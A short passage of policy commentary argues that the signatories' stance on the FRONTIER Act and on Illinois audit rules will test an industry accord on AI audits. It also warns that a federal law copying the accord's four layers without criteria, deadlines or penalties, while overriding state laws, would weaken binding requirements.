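What the signatories say about the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois audits will be a better test of the Accord. A company that has already hired an auditor has little to lose from a law that makes its rivals hire one too, so if it lobbies against compulsory audits, it should have to explain why. A federal law would leave the country with fewer binding requirements than it has now if Congress copied the Accord's four layers without adding criteria, an audit deadline or a penalty, and also overrode state laws.
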